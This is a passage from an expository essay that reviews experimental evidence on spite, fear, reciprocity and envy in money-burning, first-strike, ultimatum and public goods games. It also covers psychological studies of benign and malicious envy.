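In one decision, a student had a new partner and chose what to do if that partner had destroyed money in the first game, and what to do if he had not. A spiteful student would destroy money in both cases. In the other decision, the student had 30 crowns and an inactive partner had 60. An inequality-averse student would reduce the partner's 60 to 30, while a reciprocal student would leave it unchanged because the partner had done nothing to retaliate against.

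About 45% of students were willing to destroy only in return for destruction, and another 45% never destroyed. About 6% were inequality-averse, and 1.7%, or five people, were spiteful. Only 2% made inconsistent choices, which suggests that few students answered at random, even though destruction cost them nothing.

Spiteful people were more common among the 26 students who had destroyed money in the first game. The published percentages work out to 5 spiteful, 15 reciprocal and 2 inequality-averse students of these 26. Spite therefore accounts for about a fifth of the destruction in the ordinary game. Even that share may be too high, because Staněk and colleagues also count as spiteful people who only wanted to finish ahead.

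Asking students what they would do "if he did" and "if he did not" may encourage tit-for-tat answers, so the 45% figure for reciprocity could be somewhat inflated. Still, reciprocity helps to explain why the share of players who destroy money varies so much between experiments, from less than a tenth to almost half. About half of these students would have destroyed money if they had been sure their partner would. Few did so in the first game, presumably because few were that sure. An experimenter could get much more destruction from the same students by making them suspicious of one another.

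A treatment that doubles the rate of destruction may have made people more spiteful, or it may have made them expect worse from others, which is a serious problem for studies that use the game to measure hostility. Emotions can work through expectations in this way. In *An experimental investigation on the dark side of emotions and its aftereffects*, Ibanez and Saadaoui (2022) showed people pictures to change their mood and then had them play a costly open version of the game. Mood had no direct effect on destruction, but positive emotions made players' expectations less gloomy, which in turn made them less willing to destroy.

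Ibanez and Saadaoui found that Machiavellian traits and expecting a partner to destroy both predicted who would destroy. Their model adds the two motives together. A player destroys if her satisfaction from harming her partner, plus her wish to retaliate multiplied by the chance that he will attack, is at least as great as the cost. A more spiteful player will therefore destroy at a lower chance of attack. Sorting people into spiteful and reciprocal types overlooks those who have both motives, especially when destruction is free.

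### When destruction is self-defence

In a first-strike game, unlike the joy-of-destruction game, a player can protect herself by disabling her opponent first. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014), pairs of players accumulated earnings over many rounds, and in any round a player could "deactivate" her opponent. He then lost everything he had earned, could expect to earn much less in future and could no longer deactivate her. Jeon and Mago add that deactivating an opponent cost the attacker money.

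The destruction rate was 77.8% when both players could strike and zero when only one could. Most strikes came in the first round, and pairs with no strike in that round were much less likely to destroy each other later.

Abbink and de Haan conclude that their players were not nasty but strongly feared that others would be. The players were mistaken about each other's spite, but they were right about the danger. Once enough players are afraid, each has good reason to fear the others, because a player who strikes out of fear is as dangerous as one who strikes out of malice.

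Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, found much the same in a simpler game with one round. Jeon and Mago report that about half of the players struck when both could, and 4% when only one could. In a version where players could defend themselves instead, most of those who had previously chosen to strike chose defence. A spiteful player would have no reason to switch, since defence leaves the opponent's money intact.

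Even a frightened player who cared only about money would have done better not to strike. Simunovic points out in *The Preemptive Strike Game*, a thesis on the same game, that both players earn most by staying passive, and that the threat can make people strike even when it is unreasonable to expect an attack. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) describes a further experiment with 176 people, in which attacking cost the attacker a small amount and the opponent a larger one. Fear again increased aggression, but spite did not.

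### When only one player can destroy

Some other unilateral experiments found more destruction. Jeon and Mago report that 15.5% of players destroyed money in an experiment by Kessler and colleagues (2012), although their partners could do nothing to them. Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) found a rate of about 11% in an online game with more than 400 Americans, when players knew nothing about the other person's income or politics. Jeon and Mago take these results as evidence that at least some people get pleasure from destruction.

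The lowest figures may be consistent with each other. If 4% of people were willing to attack a defenceless stranger, a group of 30 would contain no attackers almost 30% of the time. But chance is much less likely to explain the difference between the figures of 4% or less and those of 11% or more.

Price may explain some of the gap, because Chowdhury and colleagues made destruction free, whereas players in the first-strike games had to pay. Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues (2024), in *Nastiness in Groups*, tested both conditions in a representative sample of Slovak adults. Each adult had €2 and could destroy €1 of a passive stranger's €2. Among those deciding alone, 3.3% did so when it cost 20 cents and 5.1% when it was free. Making destruction free therefore seems to increase it a little, but probably not enough to account for the whole gap.

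These adults could also choose to increase the stranger's money, which may have made destruction less tempting than in a game where the only alternative is to do nothing. Bauer and colleagues tested this with another 808 people. When people could also give, 3.2% destroyed money, compared with 4% when they could not, a difference well within the margin of error. The wider framing may matter more. Striking someone who poses no threat may look plainly wrong in a game about attack and defence, while a question about reducing a stranger's income sounds more neutral.

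In Abbink and de Haan's experiment, players could wipe out all of an opponent's past earnings and most of his prospects, but nobody did. A spiteful player with a fixed σ should find this option attractive, because the price per unit destroyed is low. Perhaps people who will destroy a small sum are not prepared to do serious harm. They may enjoy the act more than the damage, or their scruples may grow faster than their spite as the damage increases.

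### Under the cover of a group

Bauer and colleagues also studied whether people destroy more when they share responsibility with others. They ran five experiments with more than 10,000 people in total. In the first main experiment, 795 Slovak university students could each pay 50 cents to destroy €5 of someone else's €10. The students said whether they would do so if the other person destroyed their money, and whether they would if he left it alone. The second answer is the useful one for detecting spite, because fear, retaliation and inequality aversion give no reason to destroy the money of someone who has left yours alone.

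In this case, 4% of the students who decided only for themselves chose to destroy. Other students learned that they belonged to an anonymous group of three, and that one member's decision, drawn at random, would count for the whole group. They still decided alone, and nobody would find out whose decision had counted. Of these students, 13% chose to destroy.

Students destroyed more when they could act in their group's name without having to answer to anyone in it, but groups were not generally more destructive than individuals. When students sat beside the other members of their group and knew that the others would see their choices, 7% chose to destroy. When groups of three talked for up to four minutes and decided together, the figure was 2%. In a few of these groups, most members had privately favoured destruction beforehand, but 89% of those groups decided against it.

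Bauer and colleagues think sharing responsibility lets people be nasty and still think well of themselves. Another explanation they considered, that students were trying to please the other members of their group, fits poorly with what students expected. In anonymous groups, 46% expected both other members to leave the money alone, and only 7% expected both to destroy it.

Another possible explanation is that destruction had a lower expected cost in an anonymous group. Each decision had a one-in-three chance of counting, which cut the expected cost of choosing destruction by two-thirds. The expected damage fell by the same proportion, so the change makes no difference to someone who cares about damage per euro. But someone who simply enjoys choosing the nasty option could do so more cheaply. The lower cost cannot be the full explanation, because students whose groups could see their choices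 faced the same odds and destroyed less.

Among 4,243 adults, destruction against someone who had left their money alone also rose when they acted as part of a group, from 13% to 21%, although the survey company did not assign people to the two conditions purely at random. In the later experiment with a passive stranger, destruction rose from 3.3% to 5.2% when it cost money. When it was free, the increase was smaller and could easily have been due to chance.

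Among adults who decided alone, 13% in one sample destroyed the money of a person who could have attacked them but had not, while 3.3% in another sample destroyed the money of a person who had no way to harm them. Bauer and colleagues suggest that people may see a player with the power to harm them as an adversary, even when they know he has not used it. The samples came from different years and different survey companies, so this comparison is not a clean test. If the explanation is right, though, the 13% figure overstates people's hostility towards strangers in general, even though it measures how they treat a peaceful partner.

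Mistakes could account for some of the remaining destruction, since 3% or 4% is a small share and about 5% of the students in the first main experiment got at least one question about the rules wrong. But 3% of those who answered every question correctly still paid to destroy when deciding for themselves, so at least a small minority seem to have destroyed deliberately.

### Destruction without an audience

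People sometimes harm others to look tough or to show who is in charge. Anonymous players cannot gain status this way, and in a hidden treatment the victim may not know that anyone has harmed him. The desire for status is therefore a poor explanation for the destruction that still occurs under these conditions.

In Bauer and colleagues' experiment, destruction fell from 13% to 7% when the rest of the group could see each student's choice. The students evidently expected disapproval. Players in Abbink and Herrmann's game also destroyed less when the victim would know that a person had done it. These results suggest that a wish to impress is not an important motive, since it should make people destroy more when others can see them.

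Jeon and Mago summarise an experiment by Vorlaufer (2019) with 480 people in rural Namibia. When participants were anonymous to one another but not to the experimenter, 29.8% destroyed money, compared with 15.8% when they had to tell the experimenter in person what they had chosen. When even the experimenter could not identify them, 19.4% did. Having to report the choice in person seems to restrain people, but making them anonymous to the experimenter as well did not increase destruction.

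Even when players are anonymous, they may privately want to be ahead, and Abbink and Sadrieh accept that some of their players may have wanted this. They reply that people in other experiments usually dislike being ahead as well as being behind. That is true of most people, but the players whose behaviour needs explaining are a small minority, who may be different.

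## Ultimatum games and costly punishment

Most people will not pay to destroy the money of a stranger who has done nothing to them. Far more people give up money to make someone else lose it in the *ultimatum game*. In this game, one player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. Most researchers think responders reject low offers to punish unfairness, but a spiteful or envious responder would reject them too.

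### Offers and rejections

Guth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) ran the first ultimatum game experiment in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*. If both players care only about money, and the proposer knows this, he should offer almost nothing and the responder should accept. The actual offers were much higher. According to Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, the 21 proposers divided either 4 or 10 German marks and offered 37% on average, with seven offering half. When the players repeated the game a week later, the average offer fell to 32%, only two proposers offered half, and responders rejected 5 of the 21 offers.

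In later experiments, proposers most often offered an equal split. About half of responders reject offers below 30% of the total, according to *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues, 2023).

### An offer of 2 out of 10

Suppose the proposer offers 2 out of 10. Rejecting the offer costs the responder 2 and the proposer 8. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, accepting gives the responder a utility of 2 − 6α, because she ends up 6 behind, and rejecting gives her 0, so she rejects if α > 1/3. A spiteful responder gets 2 − 8σ from accepting and 0 from rejecting, so she rejects if σ > 1/4.

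These are the same thresholds as for paying 1 to remove 4 from a richer player, because the price of destruction is again 1/4. As in that case, we can't tell from her choice alone whether she is envious or spiteful.

The price rises quickly with the offer:

| Offer out of 10 | Inequality-averse or envious responder rejects if | Spiteful responder rejects if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | α > 0.13 | σ > 0.11 |
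| 2 | α > 0.33 | σ > 0.25 |
| 3 | α > 0.75 | σ > 0.43 |
| 4 | α > 2 | σ > 0.67 |
| 5 | never | σ > 1 |

All these responders reject very low offers and become more willing to accept as the offer approaches half. A responder who wants to punish unfairness behaves the same way, because a lower offer is less fair and costs less to reject. Researchers therefore cannot determine people's motives even from a detailed record of which offers they reject.

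Some rejections clearly have nothing to do with spite. CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes experiments in Papua New Guinea in which responders commonly rejected offers of more than half. Rejecting 6 out of 10 costs the responder 1.5 for each unit removed from the proposer, so a spiteful responder would need a σ above 1.5. CORE Econ suggests that these responders disliked inequality even in their own favour, or did not want to owe a debt for a large gift. Reluctance to owe a debt seems the better explanation, because an inequality-averse responder would reject 6 out of 10 only with a β above 3, far above the Fehr–Schmidt model's limit of 1.

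### Higher stakes

If α and σ are fixed, a responder who rejects 2 out of 10 should also reject 2 million out of 10 million. Kirchsteiger (1994), in *The role of envy in ultimatum games*, thinks this is implausible. Almost everyone he discussed the experiments with said the size of the sum would affect their decision. The experiments available to him had found only a very slight effect, but they had all used fairly small sums.

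Kirchsteiger also considers a model in which a responder cares less about the other player's money as her own gain increases. She may then give up a few dollars to hurt the other player, but not a month's wages. The review *Norms and the Flexibility of Moral Action* reports that people will give up even large sums to punish those who break norms. This is compatible with the model if fewer people do so when more money is at stake. Rejections of small sums are therefore a poor guide to how much the same people would sacrifice to hurt someone.

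### Offers made by chance or by a computer

Experimenters can generate offers at random to separate dislike of an outcome from anger at the person who chose it. Blount (1995) did this with a computer and found that responders accepted unequal offers more often than when a person had made them. A responder with a σ of 0.3 should reject an offer of 2 out of 10 in either case, since she can still remove 8 from the other player, and so should an envious responder with an α of 0.5. Responders who reject only when a person made the offer must be reacting to what that person did.

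Experiments with a computer as the opponent are harder to interpret. *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability* reports that responders reject significantly less often when they believe they are playing against a computer. But if nobody receives the computer's share, rejecting the offer lowers no one else's payoff, so a spiteful responder has no reason to reject it. The drop in rejections is therefore not evidence against spite. A test of spite must keep a human recipient and change only whether a person or a computer chooses the split.

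Some people reject unequal offers even when nobody chose them. In *Fairness is based on quality not just quantity*, researchers gave responders lower-quality offers, such as money in inconvenient coins. Responders rejected more of these offers from humans than from computers, but some rejected the computer's offers too. The researchers conclude that inequality itself matters to some people. Envy or spite could also explain why responders rejected the computer's offers if they thought a person would get the better share.

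### The same offer with different alternatives

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, let a human proposer either keep 8 and offer 2 or choose one alternative, which differed between games. In one game the alternative was an equal split. In another it was to keep all 10.

*Fairness overrides reputation* reports in its summary of the results that responders rejected the offer of 2 much more often when the proposer's alternative was to offer 5 than when it was to offer nothing. Accepting led to the same payoffs in both games, as did rejecting, so a responder with a fixed α or σ should have made the same choice in both. Falk and colleagues conclude that models based only on the distribution of money cannot fully explain why people punish unkindness. Their objection applies as much to the simple spite function as to the Fehr–Schmidt model.

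Levine's model, in which ill will depends on how kind or spiteful the other player seems, can accommodate the result. A proposer who passes up an equal split seems more spiteful than one who passes up the chance to take everything. But this explanation requires dropping the claim that responders dislike other people's gains as such, since their hostility depends on what the proposer's choice shows about him.

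When the only alternative was to offer nothing, the proposer had made the kinder of his two offers. Responders who still rejected it had little reason to punish him, so envy, inequality aversion and spite are more likely explanations. These rejections are better evidence of hostility to another's gain than rejections in the ordinary game, but there were far fewer of them.

### When rejection hurts only the rejecter

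In the *impunity game*, the responder can refuse her share, but the proposer keeps his share either way. Refusing 2 out of 10 changes her payoff from 2 to 0 and leaves the proposer with 8. A spiteful responder would give up money without hurting the proposer, and an envious one would widen the gap between them from 6 to 8, so neither should ever refuse. If people refuse anyway, they must have some other motive, such as anger or pride.

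Buskens and colleagues report that Yamagishi and colleagues (2009) found people refused unfair offers about as often in the impunity game as in the ultimatum game. *Expectations in the Ultimatum Game* interprets this as a wish to send a message that one will not take part in an unfair interaction. If that is also why people reject offers in the ultimatum game, they may not be trying to reduce the proposer's payoff at all.

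But other experimenters, including Bolton and Zwick (1995), found that people hardly ever refused in the impunity game. Yamagishi and colleagues attributed the difference to wording, because Bolton and Zwick's experiment had not used the terms "accept" and "reject". Buskens and colleagues kept these terms and still found few refusals. They had 156 people at Utrecht University play 48 rounds, half of them as proposers and half as responders, with new random pairs each round. The proposer could offer either 50% or 20%. Only the responder knew whether they were playing the ultimatum game or the impunity game, so proposers could not make different offers in the two games.

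In Utrecht, responders rejected 33.3% of the unfair offers in the ultimatum game and 6.5% in the impunity game, where the proposer keeps their share even if the responder rejects. About four-fifths of the rejections in the ultimatum game therefore seem to have depended on the proposer losing money. *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes* reports a difference in the same direction among people who played both games.

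This makes pride a poor explanation for most rejections, but spite, punishment and a wish for equal payoffs remain possible. Anger alone does not explain the difference between the games, because responders said they were angrier about unfair offers in the impunity game, where they rejected far fewer. They also reported more envy there, but an envious responder can be unhappy with an offer and still accept it if refusing would put her further behind.

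Buskens and colleagues also gave responders a standard test of how they divide money between themselves and another person, which classifies people as altruistic, prosocial, individualistic or competitive. None of these responders were classified as competitive. The test might miss mild spite, or people who mind others' gains only when they are behind. Still, the group rejected a third of the unfair offers even though no one in it showed a clear general tendency to compete over payoffs.

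In the ultimatum game, the prosocial responders rejected 46% of the unfair offers and the individualistic ones rejected 27%. People who care about fairness might well reject more, but we would not expect this difference if spite drove the rejections. Buskens and colleagues note, however, that Yamagishi and colleagues found no such relationship in a 2012 study.

Buskens and colleagues tentatively favour reciprocity over inequality aversion. Responders kept frowning after rejecting an offer had made the payoffs equal, and reported anger was more closely related to rejection than reported envy was. Neither result is strong evidence, because responders reported their emotions only after all the games, and they may still have been annoyed with the proposer for making them pay to equalise the payoffs.

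### Kirchsteiger's case for envy

Kirchsteiger argues that envy can explain behaviour in ultimatum games even if players have no concern for fairness. In his basic model, the responder's utility is her own payoff minus b times the proposer's, where b is between 0 and 1. This is the spite function with b in place of σ, so what he calls envy is spite as defined here.

Kirchsteiger's main evidence is the behavior of proposers. They usually ask for more than half, even when the experimenter has assigned the roles at random, which is hard to explain if they simply want to be fair. People also give away much less in the *dictator game*, where the other player must accept any offer, than proposers offer in ultimatum games. Kirchsteiger cites one experiment in which most dictators behaved purely selfishly when even the experimenter could not observe their choices. He concludes that proposers make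 reasonable offers because they fear that envious responders will reject lower ones.

The evidence supports the first part of this conclusion better than the second. Proposers do seem to fear rejection, but they would also have reason to fear responders who punish unfairness. We can therefore learn little from selfish proposers' behavior about why responders reject their offers.

Kirchsteiger's other evidence comes from games with two rounds. If the responder rejects the first offer, she can propose a split herself, but there is less money to divide. In an experiment by Ochs and Roth (1989), 81% of these counteroffers would have given the responder less than the offer she had rejected. For example, she might turn down 3.5 out of 10 and then ask for 3 out of a remaining 5. If the proposer agrees, she gets 0.5 less than she would have under the first offer, and he gets 4.5 less.

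The price of destruction in this example is only 1/9, so she would prefer the second split if her σ were above that. An inequality-averse responder with a β of 1/4 would prefer it if her α were above 1/4. A responder willing to give up 0.5 to punish the proposer for his first offer would also prefer it. These counteroffers show that people care about more than their own money, but they are not evidence for Kirchsteiger's explanation over the others.

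Kirchsteiger accepts that envy is only one possible explanation for rejected offers and proposes a test. After accepting an offer, the responder would choose whether to increase the proposer's payoff at a cost to herself. An envious responder would never do so. If responders gave more to proposers who had made better offers, fairness would have to be part of the explanation. The test would not show why responders reject low offers, however, because someone could repay a generous offer out of fairness and still reject a low one out of envy.

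### Rejecters who are unfair themselves

A better approach is to see how the same people divide money when the other player cannot reject the split. In *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014) had participants play both the ultimatum game and the dictator game with €20. They tested 754 adults, a representative sample of a city's population, and repeated the experiment with 623 first-year university students. Responders said in advance which offers they would accept, and the researchers paid one in ten participants according to their choices.

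About 45% of the adults and 19% of the students said they would reject every offer below half, including €8 out of €20. Of these, 70% of the adults and 72% of the students split the money equally as dictators, while 17% of the adults and 15% of the students kept everything.

The fair dictators had no need to share, so they probably valued equal division for its own sake. Spite probably doesn't explain their rejections, because a spiteful dictator would have kept the money. It is more likely to explain the rejections by the unfair dictators, who gave nothing themselves but demanded an equal split from others. They rejected unequal offers about as often as the fair dictators did, and more often than people who had given something but less than half.

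Brañas-Garza and colleagues call this combination an "unequivocal symptom of competitive spite". They rightly rule out plain selfishness, since a selfish responder would accept €8. But an envious person who does not mind being ahead would make the same two choices, as would an inequality-averse person with a high α and a β below 1/2. A dictator who gives away €1 narrows the gap by €2, so she shares only if her β is above 1/2.

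Unfair dictators may also just be hypocrites who are happy to take advantage of others but get angry when others do the same to them. Their anger might be unjustified, but it would still be a reaction to how the proposer had treated them.

The high rejection rate among the adults also suggests that many people were following a rule. Rejecting €8 out of €20 requires an α above 2 or a σ above 2/3. It seems unlikely that almost half of a city's adults dislike being behind, or other people's gains, that strongly. More of them may have thought that the money should be split equally. Interviewers also read the instructions to the adults in their homes, which may have encouraged answers that sounded principled.

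A looser definition of spite can produce a much higher estimate of how common it is. In *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment*, 263 of 453 participants rejected at least one unfair offer. The paper calls 144 of these rejecters altruistic punishers because they also paid to punish people who had treated somebody else unfairly. It calls the other 119, or 45% of the rejecters, spiteful.

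The two groups did differ in prosocial behaviour. On a measure with an average of zero, the altruistic punishers scored 0.35 and the others about −0.33 (calculated from the published figures). But refusing to pay to defend a stranger is not evidence of spite, since many people will stand up for themselves and leave other people's disputes alone.

### Paying to punish people who contributed more

In a *public goods game*, people can punish group members who contributed generously as well as those who did not. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter (2008) ran the game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. In each of ten rounds, the four members of a group received 20 tokens each and decided how many to contribute to a common project. Each token contributed earned every member 0.4 tokens. If everyone contributed everything, each member got 32 tokens, but an individual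 always earned more by keeping her own tokens.

After seeing what the others had contributed, members could pay one token to remove three from someone else. Herrmann and colleagues call this *antisocial punishment* when the target had contributed at least as much as the punisher. Students did this a lot in Muscat and Athens but little in cities such as Boston and Melbourne. In some cities, they punished generous contributors as harshly as people who had contributed less than the punisher.

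Envy of the target's money is an unlikely motive when the target contributed more than the punisher. Suppose one student contributes 5 tokens and another contributes 15. Both get the same return from the project, but the first keeps 10 more tokens. If she pays to punish the second, she destroys the money of someone who earned less than she did in that round. A spiteful person would do this if her σ were above 1/3, and so might someone who wanted the largest possible lead. Antisocial punishment therefore looks much more like spite than an ultimatum rejection does.

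Antisocial punishment could also be revenge. Groups stayed together for all ten rounds, and students who contributed little risked punishment from the others. They did not learn who had punished them, but could guess it was someone who had contributed more. Across all 16 cities, students did more antisocial punishing when they had received more punishment in the previous round. The relationship was clear in seven cities, weaker in two and not statistically significant in the other seven. Revenge therefore explains some of the antisocial punishment, but perhaps not all of it.

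Herrmann and colleagues suggest several other motives. Some students may have wanted people who were already contributing to contribute even more. This fits the finding that the highest contributors received less antisocial punishment in most cities. Others may have resented generous people for making them look bad. This resentment is close to malicious envy, though its object would be the other person's moral standing rather than her money. Herrmann and colleagues also mention a taste for dominance and a desire to earn more than others, and their experiment cannot rule these out.

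Punishment of low contributors varied only slightly between cities, while antisocial punishment varied a great deal. Simple differences in spite do not seem to explain this, because students who were more hostile to everyone should also have punished low contributors much more. The cities seem to have differed most in whether students treated people who contributed more as acceptable targets.

Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with a weak rule of law and in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. These are correlations based on students from only 16 cities, so they cannot show that weak institutions cause antisocial punishment. But they make it risky to generalize about human spite from the amount of destruction in one country.

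Students also contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment, with a correlation of −0.90. Average contributions ranged from 18 tokens out of 20 in Boston to 5.7 in Athens. In five cities, letting students punish each other did not significantly increase contributions.

### How many rejecters are hostile to others' gains

The results of Brañas-Garza and colleagues give a rough estimate of how many people reject unequal offers for reasons that might include spite. Multiplying the share of people who rejected all unequal offers by the share of these rejecters who kept everything as dictators shows that about 8% of the adults and 3% of the students did both. These figures are similar to the share of people who destroy a stranger's money in some unilateral games.

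The true share of spiteful people could be lower, because envious people and angry hypocrites also fit the description. It could also be higher, because the estimate counts only people who reject every unequal offer, which leaves out those with milder spite. Someone with a σ of 0.3 would reject €4 out of €20 but accept €6.

Most ultimatum rejections are therefore weak evidence that people dislike others' gains in themselves. Responders usually want the proposer to lose money, as the impunity game suggests, but many would have accepted the same offer if the proposer had had no fairer option. Charness and Rabin found a similar pattern in other simple games, where people cared more about increasing everyone's payoffs than about reducing differences, but sometimes punished unfair behaviour. The ultimatum game is much better evidence that otherwise fair people will destroy money when they think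 someone has wronged them.

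## Psychological studies of malicious and benign envy

Envy, spite and anger can all lead to the same choice in an economic game. Psychologists have tried to tell these motives apart by asking people what they felt, whom they felt it towards and what they wanted to do about it. Their answers suggest that much envy involves no wish to harm anyone. People who want to pull a more fortunate person down usually think that person did not deserve the advantage.

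### Two Dutch words for envy

Dutch has separate words for two kinds of envy. *Afgunst*, which comes from a phrase meaning "to begrudge", is the hostile kind, and *benijden* is the milder one. Van de Ven, Zeelenberg and Pieters, in *Leveling Up and Down* (2009), asked 160 students at Tilburg University to describe a time when they had felt one of four emotions: *benijden*, *afgunst*, admiration or resentment. Forty students described each emotion, then rated what they had felt, wanted and done on nine-point scales. Some of the average ratings were:

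| | Benign envy | Malicious envy | Admiration | Resentment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt frustrated | 6.53 | 7.83 | 1.70 | 7.78 |
| Wanted to improve own position | 6.55 | 5.00 | 5.08 | 4.97 |
| Hoped the other would fail in something | 3.85 | 6.00 | 1.77 | 7.15 |
| Talked negatively about the other | 3.50 | 6.43 | 2.07 | 7.58 |
| Tried to hurt the other's position | 2.17 | 3.45 | 1.57 | 5.25 |

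Both kinds of envy were frustrating, whereas admiration was pleasant. Students who recalled benign envy were more eager to improve their own position, and those who recalled malicious envy were more likely to have hoped the other person would fail. But malicious envy did not lead to much direct harm. The average rating for trying to hurt the other person's position was below the middle of the scale, and speaking badly of the person was much more common.

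The students who recalled resentment were the most hostile in this study. Of their stories, 97.5% mentioned something unfair, and only 2.5% explicitly compared the student with the other person, whereas about two-thirds of the envy stories did. Their hostility therefore came from a sense of injustice, with little sign of envy. Results from ultimatum games are consistent with this, since responders reject an offer much more often when the proposer could have made a fairer one.

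The study partly measures what two Dutch words mean. In a pilot, 48 people read about a footballer who had joined a professional team and two teammates who envied him, one with *benijden* and one with *afgunst*. Of the 48, 41 thought the teammate who felt *afgunst* was more likely to foul him badly, and 42 thought the teammate who felt *benijden* was more likely to train harder. Students who know the difference between the words this well may choose memories that fit them.

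### Envy in English and Spanish

English and Spanish have one ordinary word for both kinds of envy. Van de Ven and colleagues therefore asked 70 students at Cornell University to describe a time when they had felt envy, and did not specify which kind. In Spain, 49 people noted every evening for two weeks whether they had felt envy that day, and the 39 who reported envy answered questions about it.

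The researchers then used latent class analysis, which sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers and scores each possible number of groups, with lower scores being better. Two groups scored best in both countries. The American data scored 1264 for one group, 1214 for two and 1216 for three, and the Spanish data scored 211, 163 and 164. The two groups looked like benign and malicious envy in both countries, with 38 Americans in the benign group and 32 in the malicious one, compared with 15 and 24 in Spain.

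The scores are strong evidence against a single group, but two groups fit barely better than three. A single group would also fit badly if envy varied gradually from harmless to hostile, because people's answers to different questions would then be correlated. The researchers had also chosen the American questions because similar ones had separated the two Dutch words, which made a similar split more likely.

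The American groups differed much more in hostility than in effort. On a scale from 0 to 8, the benign group's average rating for hoping the other person would fail was 0.82, and the malicious group's was 4.84. For trying harder to achieve their own goals, the averages were 5.26 and 4.44, a difference that could be due to chance. Malicious envy may therefore add a wish to pull the other person down without much weakening the wish to catch up.

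The Spanish diaries are the best evidence here about everyday envy, because people described it on the day they felt it. Even people in the malicious group, when asked whether they had hoped the other person would fail, answered on average about halfway between "no" and "somewhat". This suggests that most everyday envy is much less hostile than the kind that would make someone pay to hurt a stranger.

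### When envy turns hostile

Two judgments seem to affect which kind of envy people feel: whether the other person deserves the advantage, and whether they can do anything about their own position. In the Dutch stories, independent judges found a sense of unfairness in 77.5% of the accounts of malicious envy and 30% of the accounts of benign envy. They found a sense of having little control in 82.5% of the malicious accounts and 52.5% of the benign ones.

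The stories alone cannot show that unfairness causes hostility, because someone who already feels hostile may look for a reason to call the other person's success unfair. Van de Ven (2016), in *Envy and Its Consequences*, reviews later research and gives deservingness the larger role. Undeserved advantages produce more malicious envy. When the advantage is deserved, people who think they can get the same thing feel more benign envy. This second finding concerns only how much benign envy people feel, so it does not show that they turn hostile when they cannot catch up.

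In a dissertation on what provokes each kind of envy, Lange reports that successful people who show pride in their effort tend to provoke benign envy, while those who seem arrogant provoke malicious envy. People also appear to feel more benign envy towards closer friends. Van de Ven suspects that these effects arise because we more readily think that people we like deserve their success.

The Fehr–Schmidt model does not distinguish malicious from benign envy. Most money-burning games give the poorer player no way to earn more, so that player can act on malicious envy by destroying the richer player's money but cannot act on benign envy.

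### A questionnaire for envious people

People also differ in how easily they become envious. The Dispositional Benign and Malicious Envy Scale (BeMaS) by Lange and Crusius (2015) has five statements for each kind of envy, and people rate their agreement from 1 to 6. For example, "Envying others motivates me to accomplish my goals" measures benign envy, and "I wish that superior people lose their advantage" measures malicious envy.

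Lange and Crusius first gave 48 candidate statements to 365 people online. Across four studies with 1,094 people, they found that the tendencies toward benign and malicious envy were independent, so one is a poor predictor of the other. Within single episodes of envy, however, people in the Cornell sample who reported more of one kind tended to report less of the other, with a correlation of −0.36.

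People's scores for benign and malicious envy each predicted how they responded when they compared themselves with someone better off. According to Lange, people prone to benign envy tended to hope for success, while people prone to malicious envy tended to fear failure. Among marathon runners, those prone to benign envy set higher goals and ran faster, while those prone to malicious envy were more likely to avoid setting a specific goal. These are correlations, and good runners may find it easier to be inspired by better ones.

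*The Evil Queen's dilemma* reports a similar pattern for narcissism in five studies with 1,225 people. Benign envy was associated with the self-promoting side of narcissism and malicious envy with its antagonistic side. Malicious envy may therefore partly reflect a generally hostile personality, which would make it harder to separate from spite.

### Making things harder for someone else

In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Behler describes two experiments that she and her colleagues published in 2020. Participants wrote about a time they had felt envious or grateful, or about something neutral, such as a trip to the grocery store. In the first experiment, a researcher posing as another participant then dropped pencils nearby. Envious participants were less likely to help, and those who did help picked up fewer pencils.

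In the second experiment, participants chose puzzles for another person, who had to finish them quickly to earn a reward. Envious participants were more likely to choose difficult puzzles and to admit that they wanted to hurt the other person's chances.

This is better evidence of a wish to harm than most questionnaires provide, because the participants believed that someone would lose a reward. But the victim was a stranger, not the person they had envied. Giving a stranger a hard puzzle cannot close the gap with a more successful friend or colleague, so malicious envy in the strict sense does not explain it. Perhaps remembering an envious episode made people hostile, or made them feel inferior and want someone else to do badly. Behler mentions no cost for assigning hard puzzles, so we also don't know whether anyone would have paid to do it.

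People who might be envied seem to expect trouble. Association for Psychological Science's *Fear of Being Envied Makes People Behave Well Toward Others* describes an experiment in which volunteers learned that they would receive a five-euro prize. Some had apparently earned it with a good quiz score and others had not. Those with an undeserved prize were more likely to spend time giving advice to someone who might envy them. In another experiment, volunteers who thought they might be maliciously envied were more likely to help pick up erasers.

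At least one of the richer players in Zizzo and Oswald's money-burning game responded to a similar fear by burning other players' money first. The prize-winners could be nice to others, but players in this game could affect others only by burning their money, so the results cannot show how many frightened players would have preferred to appease the others.

### Choosing not to know what others earn

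If envy is painful, people might prefer not to learn that someone else has more. *Do people harness deliberate ignorance to avoid envy and its detrimental effects?* (Bruttel, Güth and colleagues, 2020) tested this in pairs. One player received €3. Her partner received €15 with a probability of 85% and €3 otherwise, and could do nothing to her. In one treatment, she could only choose whether to find out how much he had. In another, she could also reduce his payoff by up to €12 without changing her own. In a third, she learned his payoff automatically and could then reduce it. Deductions could never leave him with less than €3.

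Only 13.7% of players avoided the information when they could not reduce their partner's payoff, and 20.7% did when they could, a difference that could be due to chance. Among players who could not reduce the payoff, those who avoided the information were no more prone to malicious envy than the rest. Among players who could, those who avoided it were less prone to malicious envy, the opposite of what one would expect if people were protecting themselves from envy.

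Players who chose not to know how much their partner had took €3.91 on average, compared with €2.43 among players who had to learn that their partner had €15. There were only 17 players in the first group and 30 in the second, so the difference could be due to chance. But it does not support the idea that people avoid information to keep themselves from hurting someone.

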